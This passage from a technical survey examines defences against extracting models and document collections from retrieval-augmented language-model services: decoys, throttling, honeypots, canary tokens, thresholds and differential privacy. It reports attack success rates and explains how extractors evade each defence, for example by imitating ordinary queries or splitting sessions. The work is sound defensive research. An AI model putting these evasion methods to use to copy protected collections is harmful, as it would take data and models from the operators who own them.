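At α = 1%, Wald's formula gives about 11 encounters before detection. The true average is nearer 13, because each pursuit adds 3 nats to the total, which usually overshoots the threshold. If the extractor pursues decoys only 2% of the time, detection takes about 1,180 encounters. The last column of the table assumes that one answer in 50 contains a decoy.

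| Extractor's pursuit rate | Nats per encounter | Encounters to detection | Queries to detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.43 | about 11 | about 540 |
| 10% | 0.14 | about 32 | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.041 | about 112 | about 5,600 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | about 1,180 | about 59,000 |

The operator would probably expose the first extractor partway through the 2,000 or more queries needed to copy the 10,000-passage collection described earlier, but the last could finish long before an alarm. However, an extractor who can't tell decoys from real leads has to pursue both at the same rate, so one who follows only 2% of the decoys also misses 98% of the genuine leads of that kind.

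The operator doesn't know the extractor's rate in advance. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's theory to infinitely many possibilities, but when ordinary and suspicious rates are adjacent, the relative entropy still falls to zero at the boundary. Chernoff describes a remedy called an indifference zone, a range in which either verdict is acceptable. An operator might look for rates of 5% or more and accept either verdict between 1% and 5%. A simple test of 5% against 1% would tend to clear an extractor at 2%, because on average each encounter would count slightly in the extractor's favour.

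Differences among honest users are a more serious problem. An average pursuit rate of 1% could mean that 5% of users follow up a fifth of all decoys and the rest never follow up any. A test based on a 1% rate for everyone would eventually flag nearly all of that 5%. On the service imagined earlier, with 100,000 accounts, about 5,000 honest accounts would react as the 50 extractors do. Flagging every account that reacts this way would give a precision of about 1%. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% would limit power to 20%, by the same argument that gave the α/π bound for matching groups.

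Decoys also don't solve the problem of colluding accounts. If the 540 queries in the first row were spread over 50 accounts, each account would average about 11 queries and 0.2 decoy encounters, so an operator would still have to work out which accounts belong together.

### Randomised throttling

Khilar proposes an experiment that tests for such links directly. If the operator slows down some accounts in a campaign, the extractor may move their work to the others. The test looks for that movement:

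1. The operator fixes a flagged group of accounts, G, a separate set of accounts to watch, B, and a statistic that measures how much B's traffic rises when G is throttled.
2. The operator divides the coming period into blocks and randomly decides, in advance, in which blocks to throttle G.
3. Afterwards, the operator computes the statistic for the actual schedule, and again for every schedule that the random draw could have produced, using the same recorded traffic from B.
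4. The p-value is the probability, under the random draw, of a schedule whose statistic is at least as large as the actual one.

If throttling G has no effect on B, then B's traffic would have been the same under any throttling schedule. The actual schedule was drawn at random from a known list, so the chance that it falls among the most extreme 1% is at most 1%. This is Ronald Fisher's randomisation test, applied to a treatment that switches on and off over time.

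The argument requires no assumptions about ordinary traffic. The false-alarm rate does not rise if traffic drifts, honest users cluster, or an extractor has contaminated years of calibration history. Bad history can still reduce detection power by leading the operator to throttle or watch the wrong accounts.

In Khilar's simulations, each of 12 weekly blocks had an even chance of throttling. Excluding the two schedules that always or never throttle leaves 4,094 possible schedules, so a result must rank among the 40 most extreme to be significant at the 1% level. With six blocks, there would be only 62 schedules and even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 1.6%, so a test at the 1% level needs at least seven blocks.

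Khilar simulated model extraction by adding a campaign of 50 accounts to WildChat populations of 250, 2,500 and 10,000 account-weeks, each with 12 further weeks of recorded traffic. He used one of the group detectors described earlier to choose which accounts to throttle, and applied the test to the 50 accounts most closely aligned with the throttled ones. In 120 runs where throttling did not affect the monitored accounts, the test produced one false alarm at the 1% level, about as many as expected.

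When the throttled group contained about half of the colluders, the test detected every campaign that reassigned the throttled work in the same week or the next. Campaigns that dropped the work lost 40% of their throughput. In the population of 10,000, the detector had already found all 50 colluders, so the campaign had no other accounts to take over the work and there was no reassignment for the test to detect.

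When half the accounts in an honest team of 20 were throttled, the team triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs because its accounts shared a queue of work. Throttling really did affect the other accounts, so these weren't false alarms as the proof defines them. The test establishes that accounts depend on one another, but this is also true of accounts at a company whose software switches to a spare account when one slows down. Throttling could even affect unconnected users if it freed enough capacity to speed up the service for them.

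A positive result is stronger evidence of extraction when fewer ordinary groups behave like this. Suppose one in ten of the ordinary groups that a monitor flags has such a backup arrangement, and 90% of those trigger the test. About 10% of ordinary flagged groups would then test positive, so a positive result would multiply the odds of extraction by about 10. If nearly all of them had backups, a positive result would be almost no evidence of extraction. Khilar points out that only service providers can measure this rate.

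### Extractors that give nothing away

An extractor who works through a fixed list of queries never follows a decoy unless the list includes it. Khilar tested a related case in a toy simulation where each answer ended with a suggested follow-up question, chosen at random from four equivalent ones. If suggestions shown to one account influence another account's queries, the two are probably sharing answers. When 10% of suggestions were followed, the test detected, within four weeks, a campaign that shared them in 62% of runs. It never detected a campaign with fixed prompts, and its detection rate for an honest team that shared answers was the same as for the first campaign.

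A fixed list of queries does not respond to changes in what is returned, just as the replayed recording in Mo and Sinopoli's problem did not respond when a real machine would have. But ordinary users seldom respond to decoys either, so in the decoy example, an extractor who never follows one provides only 0.01 nats of evidence per encounter, and detection takes about 460 encounters.

A change that most people react to would work better. If the service sometimes asked users to clarify what they meant, and 60% of ordinary users replied, six unanswered requests in a row would be enough to raise an alarm at α = 1%. But legitimate software that sends prepared queries wouldn't reply either, and an extractor could easily learn to reply.

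Changing responses does not help detect an extractor who reacts to every response as ordinary users do. P1ᵘ then equals P0ᵘ for every u, each exchange has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no choice of responses raises power above α. A deliberate extractor may have to give up much of the collection to behave this way, since it must leave real leads alone too. A relay gets the same protection without that loss, because its customers see the altered answers and decide what to ask next.

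Throttling may still work against a relay, because its operators decide how to move requests between accounts. Campaigns have reportedly switched routes when they lost access. But an honest reseller with several accounts might do the same, and Khilar didn't simulate a relay.

### The cost to ordinary users

*Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) points out that Chernoff's test ignores the cost of each observation. In that paper, the test can choose how many processes to inspect, and it always inspects all of them. A retrieval operator who followed the same rule would put a decoy in every answer. When experiments differ in cost, Chernoff suggests comparing them by information per unit cost, but an operator would then have to assign a cost to misleading an honest user.

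If 100,000 ordinary accounts each send 20 queries and one answer in 50 contains a decoy, honest users will see 40,000 decoys and pursue about 400. Wasting a question on a nonexistent memo does little harm, but an invented dosage in a hospital's collection could do serious harm even if only a few people saw it. The random follow-up suggestions harmed users much less, since all four were equally useful.

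Throttling harms fewer people more severely. At the precision Khilar measured in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 account-weeks, the operator would throttle roughly 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign detected. Throttling them in half of the 12 weeks would degrade service for about 100 to 250 account-weeks. The extractor could also keep collecting answers for most of a quarter before the test finished.

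A passive monitor does no better than chance at flagging extractors whose queries match ordinary use. If the operator limited these experiments to the 1% of accounts with the most suspicious queries, honest users would encounter decoys a hundredth as often, but the experiments would miss 99% of such extractors. To find them all, the operator would have to test every account.

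## Experiments with decoys, canaries and restricted retrieval

Security teams often plant decoys on their own networks, including honeytokens, which are fake assets such as a password that opens nothing. Any attempt to use one sets off an alarm. *PHANTOM* (2026) treats every interaction with a honeytoken as an unambiguous violation, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one. A decoy in a retrieval service's answer gives weaker evidence of extraction, because the service shows it to people who didn't ask for it, and an honest user may follow it up out of curiosity.

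Researchers have tested decoys and other interventions on both models and document collections. Each intervention works only if extractors differ from ordinary users in a particular way, but researchers have measured how extractors behave much more carefully than how ordinary users behave.

### A honeypot of useless knowledge

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, proposed Knowledge Trap, a defence against model extraction. It tries to make an extractor spend its queries on knowledge that is true but useless. In medicine, this includes obsolete theories such as humoral pathology, minor classification systems, and correct procedures that don't help with the task the extractor cares about. The operator builds the honeypot in four steps:

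1. A language model proposes topics. The medical version began with 4,230.
2. A filter removes topics that share many terms with the tests of the skill the operator wants to protect.
3. The operator trains a small model on 50 questions and answers about each remaining topic. A topic stays only if this raises the model's test score by no more than 2 percentage points.
4. The surviving 1,500 topics form a network. Each has a stored answer that mentions three other topics by name, and no link leads out of the network.

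An extractor who looks up the names in each answer can therefore go from one useless topic to the next for a long time. Dai and Dong report that building the medical honeypot took $4.52 in model fees and 2.8 hours of computing. About 3,300 topics reached the third step, so each training run would have taken about three seconds unless many ran in parallel.

### Scoring sessions and adding hints

The service scores each query in a session and starts adding hints once a score exceeds 0.6. The score is the sum of

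- 0.20 for every query;
- 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens;
- 0.15 if it contains a word such as "define" or "explain";
- 0.7(t+1)/B, up to a maximum of 0.35, where t counts the queries in the session and B is the extractor's total budget.

This trigger is itself a crude passive monitor. It also uses B, which Dai and Dong set to 500 but a real operator wouldn't know.

Once a session triggers the hints, each further answer ends with a sentence that names a honeypot topic and suggests a connection with the user's subject. The service uses 20 different wordings of this sentence so that an extractor can't easily filter it out. If the user asks about the topic, the service returns the stored answer, which names three more honeypot topics.

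The hints can be false even though the stored answers are true. The service picks the unvisited topic with the most links, regardless of what the user asked, but every topic has three links, so the count doesn't distinguish them. A hint may therefore liken a modern treatment to an unrelated obsolete one, and a doctor whose session triggered the hints by mistake would also see it.

The published results don't fit the formula. A query can't score above 0.6 until the last term exceeds 0.1, which takes about 71 queries, but Dai and Dong report that hints began at the fifth query. They also report an average score of 0.86 for the extractor's queries, although the highest possible score is 0.85. The system they tested must have differed from the one they describe, so other researchers would need to confirm its detection times and false-alarm rate.

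### What the copied model lost

In the main experiment, the extractor sent 500 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and trained a small open model, the student, on the answers. The extractor found new topics in earlier answers and favored those on which the student was weakest. Dai and Dong then measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student's answer matched GPT-4.1's.

Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, Knowledge Trap reduced average agreement from 44.0% to 37.8%. The largest drop was 8.2 points, on medical exam questions, and the smallest was 2.7 points, on financial questions. Dai and Dong don't report the student's agreement before it learned from the stolen answers, so we can't tell how much of the attack's gain the honeypot removed.

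They also tested partial versions on the medical exam questions. Agreement fell by 3.9 points without detection and by 3.2 without hints. In the published algorithm, a flag only starts the hints, so detection alone should have no effect. The 3.2 points presumably came from honeypot topics that the extractor found by chance. Steering therefore roughly doubled the effect of the honeypot alone.

The loss of agreement rose from 8.2 points at 500 queries to 11.3 at 1,000, then fell to 8.1 at 2,000. Dai and Dong attribute the decline to the extractor using up many of the 1,500 topics. A honeypot of the same size would probably be less of a hindrance to someone copying a document collection. At five passages per query, an extractor needs at least 2,000 queries to copy a collection of 10,000 passages, and could fetch 1,500 decoy passages with 300 more, an increase of 15%.

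The effect also depended heavily on how the extractor chose its queries. The table shows results for the medical exam questions after 500 queries.

| How the extractor chose queries | Agreement lost (points) | Queries spent on the honeypot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed names in earlier answers | 7.8 | 75.5% |
| Picked from a pool what the student knew least | 4.4 | 29.8% |
| Targeted the student's training errors | 2.6 | 15.5% |
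| Used a list fixed in advance | 2.7 | 20.0% |
| Imitated ordinary questions | 0.9 | 7.7% |

The last loss is smaller than its standard deviation across five runs (1.1 points). An extractor who imitates ordinary questions usually doesn't trigger the hints, and ignores them if they appear.

Extractors could also weaken the trap by splitting a campaign into short sessions, because the suspicion score resets with each session. An extractor that disguised its queries lost 5.6 points of agreement in a single session, but only 1.1 points when it spread the same 500 queries over 20 sessions. In the short sessions, the hints began at the 22nd of 25 queries, too late to waste many of them. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across an account's sessions, though an extractor could respond by opening more accounts.

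### Ordinary users in the honeypot

Dai and Dong report no false triggers among 8,242 test questions or in 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 queries each. Both results follow from the formula, because a single question can score only about 0.50 and a query in a 50-query session only about 0.57, which is too low to trigger the hints. Longer sessions are a better test, since by the 100th query a long question containing "explain" would score 0.64 and trigger them. Yet Dai and Dong also report no false triggers for simulated students revising for an exam in sessions of that length, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

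Dai and Dong didn't measure how often real users would come across a honeypot topic. The closest figure is the 7.7% in the table, because the imitating extractor asked questions like those in the test set. If ordinary users' questions reach the honeypot as often, about one question in 13 would get a stored answer about an obscure subject. That seems inconsistent with their finding that the honeypot had no effect on honest users' accuracy.

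Knowledge Trap uses the honeypot only to waste queries, but visits to it could also be evidence of extraction. If ordinary users sent 7.7% of their queries there and an extractor sent 75.5%, each of the extractor's queries would supply about 1.4 nats of evidence on average, enough to raise an alarm at α = 1% after three or four queries. An extractor with a fixed list, who sent 20.0% of queries there, would be detected after about 60, and one who imitated ordinary questions perfectly could continue indefinitely. These estimates are optimistic because some ordinary users, such as a historian of medicine, would also visit the honeypot constantly.

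### Random tokens in retrieved passages

The canary tokens of Xie and colleagues test for copying instead of curiosity. Their system, CanaryRAG, protects document collections and takes its name from the stack canary, a value that a program stores beside protected memory so that an overflow will visibly overwrite it. It works as follows:

1. The retriever fetches passages as usual. The service then inserts random strings at the starts of their sentences, leaving the stored documents unchanged.
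2. The generator writes an answer. It nearly always leaves the strings out of an ordinary answer because they are meaningless, but tends to include them if a query makes it copy the passages.
3. The service checks each short block of output together with the next before releasing it. If a string appears, the service stops the answer before the user sees that string.
4. Meanwhile, a second, smaller model receives the user's query and one of the passages, with an instruction to reproduce the strings. If it reproduces too few, the query probably contains something that suppresses or disguises them, and the service raises an alarm.

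The second model matters because an extractor who knows about the strings can try to keep them out of the answer. On the medical collection, CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of attacks that made no such attempt, 94.1% of those that tried to suppress the strings and 95.6% of those that tried to disguise the output. Without the second model, these rates fell to 98.2%, 51.8% and 23.4% respectively.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much text two attacks could recover from three collections of 500 passages each, in up to 1,500 attempts. They counted a passage as recovered if the output was close to it in wording and meaning. They compared CanaryRAG with reranking, which filters passages again by relevance, and with summarising the passages before they reach the generator.

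| Collection | Attack | No defence | Reranking | Summaries | CanaryRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical conversations | Pirates | 97.4% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Medical conversations | RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia | Pirates | 78.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia | RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical questions | Pirates | 71.0% | 70.6% | 43.0% | 0.4% |
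| Biomedical questions | RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 0.2% |

In these tests, the extractor could continue no matter how many alarms it triggered. If the service instead blocked each account at its third alarm, an extractor facing a 94.1% detection rate would complete, on average, only about 0.2 undetected attempts per account.

### False alarms from canaries

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary queries, far below Mirabel's rates. It reduced a standard measure of answer quality by 0.002 or 0.003, from values between 0.473 and 0.654. Response times barely changed because the second model runs in parallel, but the defence used 1.9 times as much computation in total.

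Blocking accounts after three alarms would also affect few honest users if false alarms were independent, but they probably aren't. If they were, at a rate of 0.15%, an honest user who sent 100 queries while the service was counting alarms would have about a 0.05% chance of losing access, which is about 50 people per counting period on a service with 100,000 such users. But a student preparing an appeal may ask for the exact wording of one rule after another, and each request could set off the alarm. Xie and colleagues argue that legitimate quotation usually concerns public documents that need no protection, but that isn't true of every private collection.

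Honest instructions about format could also cause false alarms. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DataSentinel, a detector that uses a similar token test to recognise prompts that override a model's instructions. It caught the attack prompts written for two of four language models, but also flagged 96.1% of a set of complex, honest prompts. CanaryRAG's second model could similarly wrongly treat a request for a one-word answer as an attempt to suppress the strings. Xie and colleagues don't say how many of their ordinary queries contained such instructions.

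### Knowledge restated in ordinary answers

CanaryRAG cannot detect an extractor who asks ordinary questions. The generator answers in its own words, so no canary string appears in the answer, and the second model reproduces the strings as it should. Alarms are therefore about as rare as for honest users, at around one query in 1,000.

CanaryRAG tests the query, because whether one of its strings appears in the model's output depends on the query, the passages and chance. The strings never reach users, so it doesn't test how they react to a change. The earlier ceiling of α + TV therefore applies to it. The language model makes CanaryRAG an unusually good test of whether a query calls for copying.

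Xie and colleagues included requests to paraphrase or summarise among their disguised attacks. Such explicit requests can interfere with the second model's task, so those tests don't cover questions that lead to a reworded answer without asking for one. They also left out the *Silent Leaks* attack, which asks such questions, because its output is much less similar to the original documents.

They defend this choice by arguing that paraphrases lose detail and structure, that an extractor can't tell faithful summaries from invented ones, and that collecting facts one question at a time is extremely inefficient. This argument is good when applied to a novel or a technical manual whose value lies in its exact text. It is weaker for a hospital's treatment guidelines or a company's prices, because a competitor may need only the facts and each answer can draw on several passages.

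### Refusing weak matches

A retriever normally returns the k best passages even when none of them is relevant. An extractor can exploit this by sending almost any query, even nonsense, and collecting the results. A similarity threshold τ prevents this by returning a passage z for a query q only if z is among the best k and sim(q, z) ≥ τ. Queries far from every document then return nothing, so the extractor needs some idea of what the collection contains. The threshold doesn't change the results for queries close to a document.

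Qi and colleagues measured how this changed the share of retrieved passages that were new to the extractor, averaged over their four collections.

| How the attack chose queries | No threshold | With threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As far as possible from passages already copied | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| From random points typical of natural text | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| From random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
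| From random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Partly by continuing passages already copied | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| By asking ordinary-looking questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold cut the share by roughly half or more for the two most efficient attacks, but not for ordinary-looking questions. The increase in the last row doesn't necessarily mean the extractor obtained more passages, because the share can also rise if the threshold mainly removes repeats. In Chinese and Vietnamese medical collections, the share for ordinary-looking questions fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share for the attack in the first row fell by 20 points or more.

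The difference arises because ordinary-looking questions typically matched medical documents with a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while the two most efficient attacks scored about 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 separates the two groups fairly well. Raising it to between 0.5 and 0.7 stopped nearly all the attacks, but Qi and colleagues say, without giving a figure, that ordinary retrieval also got much worse.

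He et al. tested a distance limit, which works like a minimum similarity, against an attack that explores a medical collection and then searches around whatever it finds. One setting removed about half of the relevant documents from ordinary results. The attack still recovered 24.6% of the collection in the number of queries that a perfectly efficient extractor would need to copy all of it. In their other tests on the same collection, without the limit, the attack recovered about 29%. At this setting, the defence hurt ordinary users more than the extractor.

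A threshold removes weak matches regardless of who sends the query, so an extractor whose queries follow the ordinary distribution loses no more than honest users do. Mirabel instead removes a match that is suspiciously strong. A service that combined strict versions of both would return only moderately relevant passages, which would frustrate almost all users.

### Mixing in public documents

He and colleagues also mixed Wikipedia passages into the medical collection, hoping that an extractor's queries would return those instead. This hardly affected the early part of the attack, which recovered between 21.3% and 23.6% of the medical records in the minimum number of queries, whatever the proportion of Wikipedia text. Over the whole attack, recovery fell from 44.2% with one Wikipedia passage for every five medical records to 33.5% with equal numbers. Once the extractor found one medical record,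 it could look for similar ones and avoid the Wikipedia passages.

The Wikipedia passages resemble inert decoys, but He and colleagues used them only to dilute the collection. An operator could also count how often each account retrieves them. An extractor exploring at random might often retrieve an article about a football club, which someone asking about a rash should rarely do. The difference would shrink once the extractor concentrated on medical subjects. He and colleagues didn't report retrieval counts for extractors or ordinary users.

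### Summaries and rewritten documents

Qi and colleagues told the generator to summarise the retrieved passages and include only what was needed to answer the query. This reduced copying in all six attacks. In the Vietnamese collection, the overlap in wording between the output and the retrieved passages fell from 100% to 4.2% for the attack that used random tokens. The drop was smaller in the Chinese collection, from 60.7% to 36.1%. The retriever still found almost the same passages, so the defence depends on the generator leaving information out.

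He and colleagues instead had another model rewrite the passages before the generator received them. The table shows the effect on their attack and on ordinary answers. A separate language model judged the answers, and a score of 50% would mean it preferred answers based on the rewritten passages as often as those based on the originals.

| Treatment of passages | Collection recovered over the whole attack | Similarity in meaning to the originals | Preference for the rewritten version |
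| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 1.000 | 50.0% |
| Rephrased | 36.7% | 0.974 | 37.1% |
| Summarised | 0% | 0.911 | 19.6% |

Summaries prevented close copying but made ordinary answers much worse. The similarity of 0.911 suggests much of the meaning survived, but it doesn't mean 91% of the facts did, because unrelated medical records may also have fairly similar embeddings.

The 0% is also far lower than the 10.4% to 76.0% that Xie and colleagues found for summaries. The two groups used different attacks, and probably different summarisers. Xie and colleagues also accepted a looser match, while He and colleagues counted a document as recovered only if the output nearly reproduced it.

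A third approach, SAGE, rewrites the whole collection before anyone queries it. Qi and colleagues found that it reduced similarity in meaning more than summaries did, but they tested it only on their two smallest collections because of the cost. They estimated that rewriting their 517,000 corporate emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. An operator might accept that cost and delay for a valuable collection that rarely changes.

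### The behaviour each intervention depends on

| Intervention | What the extractor has to do | Who escapes | Measurements for ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge honeypot | Follow names in earlier answers | Someone who imitates ordinary questions | False triggers and accuracy, on test questions and simulated sessions |
| CanaryRAG | Make the generator copy passages | Someone content with restated facts | False alarms and answer quality, on research datasets |
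| Similarity threshold | Send queries unrelated to the documents | Someone who asks relevant questions | About half of relevant documents lost at one setting |
| Added public documents | Explore at random | Someone who searches near known records | None |
| Summaries | Need the exact wording | Someone who wants the general content | Much less preferred answers, according to a language model |

Someone who asks relevant, ordinary-looking questions and wants only the facts largely escapes all five. The honeypot is most like the decoy tests described earlier, but it adds hints only after its passive score marks a session as suspicious, so many extractors whose queries look normal would never see a hint.

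None of these researchers measured how often real users encounter decoys or follow them up, and an operator would need both rates to set a false-alarm threshold. If nobody followed up any of 300 independent encounters, the average follow-up rate would probably be below 1%. A service that put a decoy in one answer out of 50 and received as many requests as the public university trace would reach 300 encounters in about two weeks. Learning how the follow-up rate varies between users would take much longer, because each person would see only a few decoys.

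## Limiting what leaks without identifying the extractor

An operator who can't identify the extractor can still limit what every user learns. An extractor then gains little by imitating ordinary users, because most such schemes apply the same limit whoever is asking. But a limit strict enough to stop copying may also leave honest users with poor answers.

### Refusals that reveal the answer

Statistical agencies faced this problem long before language models existed, because they wanted to publish totals and averages without revealing anyone's personal data. One approach, query auditing, refuses a question if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would disclose an individual value. In *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed that the refusal itself can disclose the value.

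Suppose a database has reported that the highest of three salaries is £90,000, and someone then asks for the highest of the first two. If that is also £90,000, the database can safely answer. If it is lower, an answer would reveal that the third person earns £90,000, so the database refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so the refusal reveals the same fact. To prevent this, the database must base its decision to refuse only on the questions and the earlier answers, which the person asking already has. It then has to refuse the second question even when an answer would be harmless.

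A retrieval service that refuses only when the best match is a confidential file has the same weakness, because each refusal confirms that such a file exists. With a similarity threshold, an empty result also reveals that no document is close to the query.

Individually harmless answers can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Outsiders can use a series of keyword searches to estimate how many documents a company's search engine holds. In *Aggregate Suppression for Enterprise Search Engines* (2012), Mingyang Zhang, Nan Zhang and Gautam Das proposed altering search results to spoil such estimates while keeping individual searches useful. This was an early case of changing retrieval to protect a collection, but it hid facts about the whole collection, such as its size, rather than the documents themselves.

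### Differential privacy

Instead of refusing, a service can answer every question with some randomness. Nissim was one of four researchers who put this idea on a formal footing in 2006 with differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the output. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, surveys its use in RAG. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of outputs,

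Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy loss, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The δ allows for rare failures.

Here, unlike in the earlier sections, the outsider runs the test, to find out whether a document is in the collection, and the operator limits the test's power. If δ = 0 and the outsider accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, power can't exceed 2.7% at ε = 1, 99.3% at ε = 5, or 99.996% at ε = 10. An ε of 10, which is common in work on RAG, therefore guarantees almost no protection against membership inference.

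A random choice of passages can satisfy the definition. Suppose the service wants about k passages and has to choose a relevance threshold. It could proceed as follows:

1. It counts the passages above each candidate threshold and scores the threshold by how far that count is from k, with a minus sign. Adding or removing one document changes the score by at most 1.
2. It picks a threshold at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε × score/2).

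One document can change the weight of any threshold, and the sum of all the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) each. The probability of choosing any threshold therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires when δ = 0. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) uses this technique, called the exponential mechanism, to choose its threshold.

Only the threshold is private at this point. The passages above it still reach the generator, which could copy them. The service also can't show users a random selection of genuine passages. Zhang points out that a document would never appear if it weren't in the collection, so differential privacy allows it to appear with probability at most δ when it is.

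The answer itself therefore needs protection. The method in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (2024) divides the retrieved documents into groups and runs the generator once on each. Each run votes on every token, and the service uses a randomized mechanism to select the winner. Changing one document changes at most one vote per token. A refined version, DPSparseVoteRAG, spends privacy budget only on tokens the model would have written differently without the documents.

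### What many answers cost

Privacy losses add up. If each of T answers has a loss of ε, the total can reach Tε, or 1,000 for 100 answers at ε = 10. Better accounting hardly helps when ε is this high. Zhang calculates that, for 100 answers, the best general bound reduces the total from 100 to about 83.5 at ε = 1, but only from 200 to 199.6 at ε = 2.

The total covers every account, so attackers can't avoid it by colluding, but honest users also add to it. At ε = 10 per answer, the 7,106 requests in the public university trace would bring the total to 71,060 in a week. To keep the total at 10 over the 2,000 queries needed to copy 10,000 passages, an operator could allow each answer an ε of only 0.005 by simple addition, or about 0.03 using a tighter theorem with a δ of one in a million. According to Zhang, DPSparseVoteRAG mostly needs an ε of at least 10 per answer to outperform a model that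 retrieves nothing.

Two groups of methods keep privacy loss from growing with the number of queries. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget, which limits that document's total loss however many queries arrive. Its system, MURAG, draws on a document's budget only when the document's relevance to a query passes a threshold, and stops using the document when the budget runs out. DP-SynRAG, another system in Zhang's survey, uses its whole budget once, to create a synthetic collection that replaces the original. Later answers add no privacy loss as long as the service never consults the real documents again, but any detail missing from the synthetic collection is unavailable to all users.

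| Method | What the budget covers | Reported privacy loss | Reported δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | 2 to 40 | 0.0001 |
| DP-KSA | One answer | 1 to 8 | 0.0001 |
| MURAG | All answers, through a budget for each document | 10 | 0 |
| DP-SynRAG | All answers, through a synthetic collection | 10 | 0.001 |

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents DP-KSA, which releases only keywords that many of the retrieved documents support, then writes the answer from those. Zhang reports that it beats a model without retrieval when ε is about 2 or higher.

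The values of δ are large for a big collection. A procedure that published each document in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy the definition, and would publish an average of ten documents from a collection of 10,000. None of these systems works that way, but the guarantee allows it.

### Accuracy and exhausted documents

Wu and colleagues tested MURAG with three language models on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 400 linked questions from MQuAKE, and 100 questions from patients to doctors. They report that it gave useful answers to hundreds of queries within a total privacy budget of about 10, while protecting each answer separately required up to 1,000. The system also resisted the interrogation attack, which tests whether a particular document is in the database.

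Those results used a budget that allowed each document to be charged once. This suits Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where most documents were relevant to only one or two of the sampled questions. In the university trace, the most popular policies would probably be unavailable after the first morning. An extractor could also retire much of the collection by asking about it, which would stop the copying but also make those documents unavailable to everyone else.

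Accuracy can be a poor measure of how much usefulness a system loses by protecting privacy. In one set of results for the basic voting method, average scores stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 as the privacy budget rose from 5 to 40. Scores that change so little may depend very little on the retrieved documents.

The method in *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) retrieves 10 documents when the total privacy loss is 100, 15 when it is 10, and 50 when it is 1. With a small privacy budget, each document can contribute very little, so the system needs many documents to agree to produce a clear answer.

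### Facts in one document and facts in many

Differential privacy makes the answers nearly the same whether or not any one document is present. If 50 patient records all show that a drug causes headaches, removing one leaves the pattern intact, and a differentially private system can still report it. An extractor who wants the hospital's general clinical experience can therefore collect it without violating the guarantee. The privacy loss bound for a group of m documents is mε, so when ε = 10, a fact supported by 20 documents has a bound of 200, which is too loose to give meaningful protection.

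The same arithmetic applies to people with several records. A patient with 20 documents in the collection also has a bound of 200. Zhang notes that the usual test collections don't include the number of records per person.

In a university rulebook, by contrast, only one document may hold the answer to a student's question. A service with strong differential privacy has to respond almost as if that document didn't exist, so the student may lose the answer, as with Mirabel. Differential privacy works best when honest users want information that many documents share and the operator wants to hide what is unique to each. An operator who wants to sell access to the collection's general knowledge without letting anyone copy it needs a different defense.

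None of the attacks Zhang lists for these systems tried to copy a whole collection. Two tested membership, and one counted the names leaked over 1,100 queries.

### Noise and repeated questions

Operators of models can also add noise to their answers but, as in the noisy-parity example, an extractor can average away fresh, independent noise by repeating each question. Even if a classifier gives the wrong one of two labels 40% of the time, about 130 repetitions are enough for the majority answer to be right 99% of the time. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this works whenever the error rate ρ is below one half. If extraction takes q queries without noise, it takes at most

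8q ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²

with noise, where δ is now a small probability of failure. With q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1.8 million. A more specialised algorithm needed only 36,546 queries on a model that recognised handwritten digits, compared with 900 for a different algorithm without noise. At Amazon's prices at the time, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65.

Returning the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated prevents an extractor from simply averaging out the noise. But the extractor can reword the question, so the noise must also be correlated across similar questions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that draws a slightly different model for each query, so that the error rate varies by input. The defence defeated the best extraction algorithms that choose their own queries, but a simpler algorithm that learned from random examples still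 recovered the model.

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analyse such defences under law matching, where passive monitoring can't help. They compare the error in the extractor's copy with the error that users have to accept. Suppose each answer is off by about 10 points. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 answers reduces the error to about 1 point. If the errors are correlated over long stretches, so that the variance of the average falls only as n^(−0.2), averaging 100 answers still leaves about 6.3 points, and if the error is constant, it stays at 10 points however many answers are averaged.

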